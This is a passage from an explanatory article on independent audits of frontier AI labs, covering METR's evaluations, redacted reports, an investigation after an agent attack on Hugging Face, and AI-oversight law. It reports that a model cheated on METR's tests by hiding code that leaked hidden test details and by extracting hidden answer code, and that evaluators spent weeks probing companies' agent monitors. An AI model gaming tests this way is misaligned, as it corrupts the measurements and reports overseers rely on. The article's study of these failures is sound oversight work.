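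McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. The argument is serious, but a company could use it to withhold almost any evidence of rapid progress. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest offering ever. Evidence of very fast progress might attract investors but also alarm regulators, so it is hard to guess whether publishing the details would have helped or hurt the company commercially.

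Evidence redacted from the public version of a report can still be shown to some readers. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and suggests that legislators should want to see METR's full report. A second evaluator, bound by the same secrecy, could also repeat part of the analysis. This would be equivalent to the back-checks in Gujarat and would show whether METR's conclusions depend on who reads the evidence.

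Some findings can be useful even when few details are published. In 2026, METR tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's system, and a second spent three weeks on OpenAI's with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. Both exercises exposed several new weaknesses, which the companies can fix without publishing how to exploit them.

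### A model that cheats on the evaluator's tests

An evaluator can have good access to a model and still be unable to measure it. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. OpenAI gave METR the final model and let it read the model's raw reasoning.

METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed details of the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

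The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | – |

How METR counts cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on six and fails two. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If METR leaves out the six attempts, the rate is 50%, but it is based on only four tasks. METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, which can underestimate a model that could have done the task properly but took a shortcut.

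METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Retesting the model under stricter instructions might reduce the cheating, since changing the prompt had a large effect on cheating in the ImpossibleBench experiments, but the model would then be tested under different conditions from other models. More access to the company's systems would not show how the model would have performed without cheating.

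Because its own test of GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, METR had to rely partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had measured and shared, along with the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research.

METR also drew some reassurance from the cheating. The model misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents that the company then shared with METR, so METR reasoned that the monitoring would probably catch worse behaviour too. A later model that misbehaved less could be better behaved or better at hiding its misbehaviour. METR said that tests before a release cannot show which is true, and that finding out requires deep access to internal systems. Its November agreement with OpenAI provides some of that access by covering training records as well as the finished model.

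OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned that readers should not interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

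### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate. They planned to visit for two days but ended up spending six days there over three visits, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The investigators noticed gaps in the transcripts of the agents' activity and received a more complete set only on the last visit.

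Six days is very little time for people to read the records of a large group of agents. The investigators acknowledged that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, which they said have much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident, very hard to understand or missing key details.

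Using AI agents to read the records was probably unavoidable and is likely to become normal as companies run more agents. But a model reading the transcripts might miss the same things as the model that wrote them, as happens when models judge each other's answers. Reading a random sample of transcripts in full would show how much the AI readers miss, but the investigators had no complete set to sample from on their first two visits.

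OpenAI redacted non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from the company. They stood by their findings, said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they admitted that their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting the report were influenced by not wanting to discourage AI companies from inviting outside investigators after future incidents.

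A right to publish can't fully prevent this kind of self-restraint, because the evaluator holds back before the company asks for anything. As long as companies can choose whether to let investigators in, an investigator who wants to be useful after future incidents has a reason to soften their criticism.

### What the law requires

President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September. The one-page accord includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures, but it does not specify how the reviews should work or give investigators a right of entry. Signing was voluntary, and Trump has called the accord "morally binding". It may still have had some effect, since OpenAI presented its November agreements as supporting its commitments under the accord.

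Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. These would take away a company's choice about whether and when to let an auditor in. That choice is the main weakness of the current arrangements. The audits' value will depend on who selects the auditor, what the auditor can see and how much of the report becomes public. New York City's hiring law also requires a yearly audit, but many employers avoided it by deciding that the law did not apply to them.

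Two California bills introduced in 2025 mainly concern the auditors themselves. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and give the public a way to report auditor misconduct. Registration would make it easier to exclude a dishonest auditor, but it doesn't require any company to have an audit. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers or models, and its original version offered certified developers some protection against lawsuits. That protection would give companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier unless the state supervised certifiers closely.

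States can also sue developers. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A court can order a company to hand over documents that it would not show a voluntary evaluator. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the state has to argue a case instead of assessing the company neutrally.

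Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models before release, in addition to the companies' own tests. This commitment covers models that could pose what EU law calls systemic risks. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding, and following the code is one way to show compliance with the Act.

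The code lets a company skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. In the second case, it has to allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This is a practical answer to the shortage of evaluators, but a company may qualify for this exception more easily if it sets demanding qualifications or offers unattractive terms. The code also requires only tests of a model, so a company could comply without letting anyone examine how it uses its agents internally or how it makes decisions about safety.
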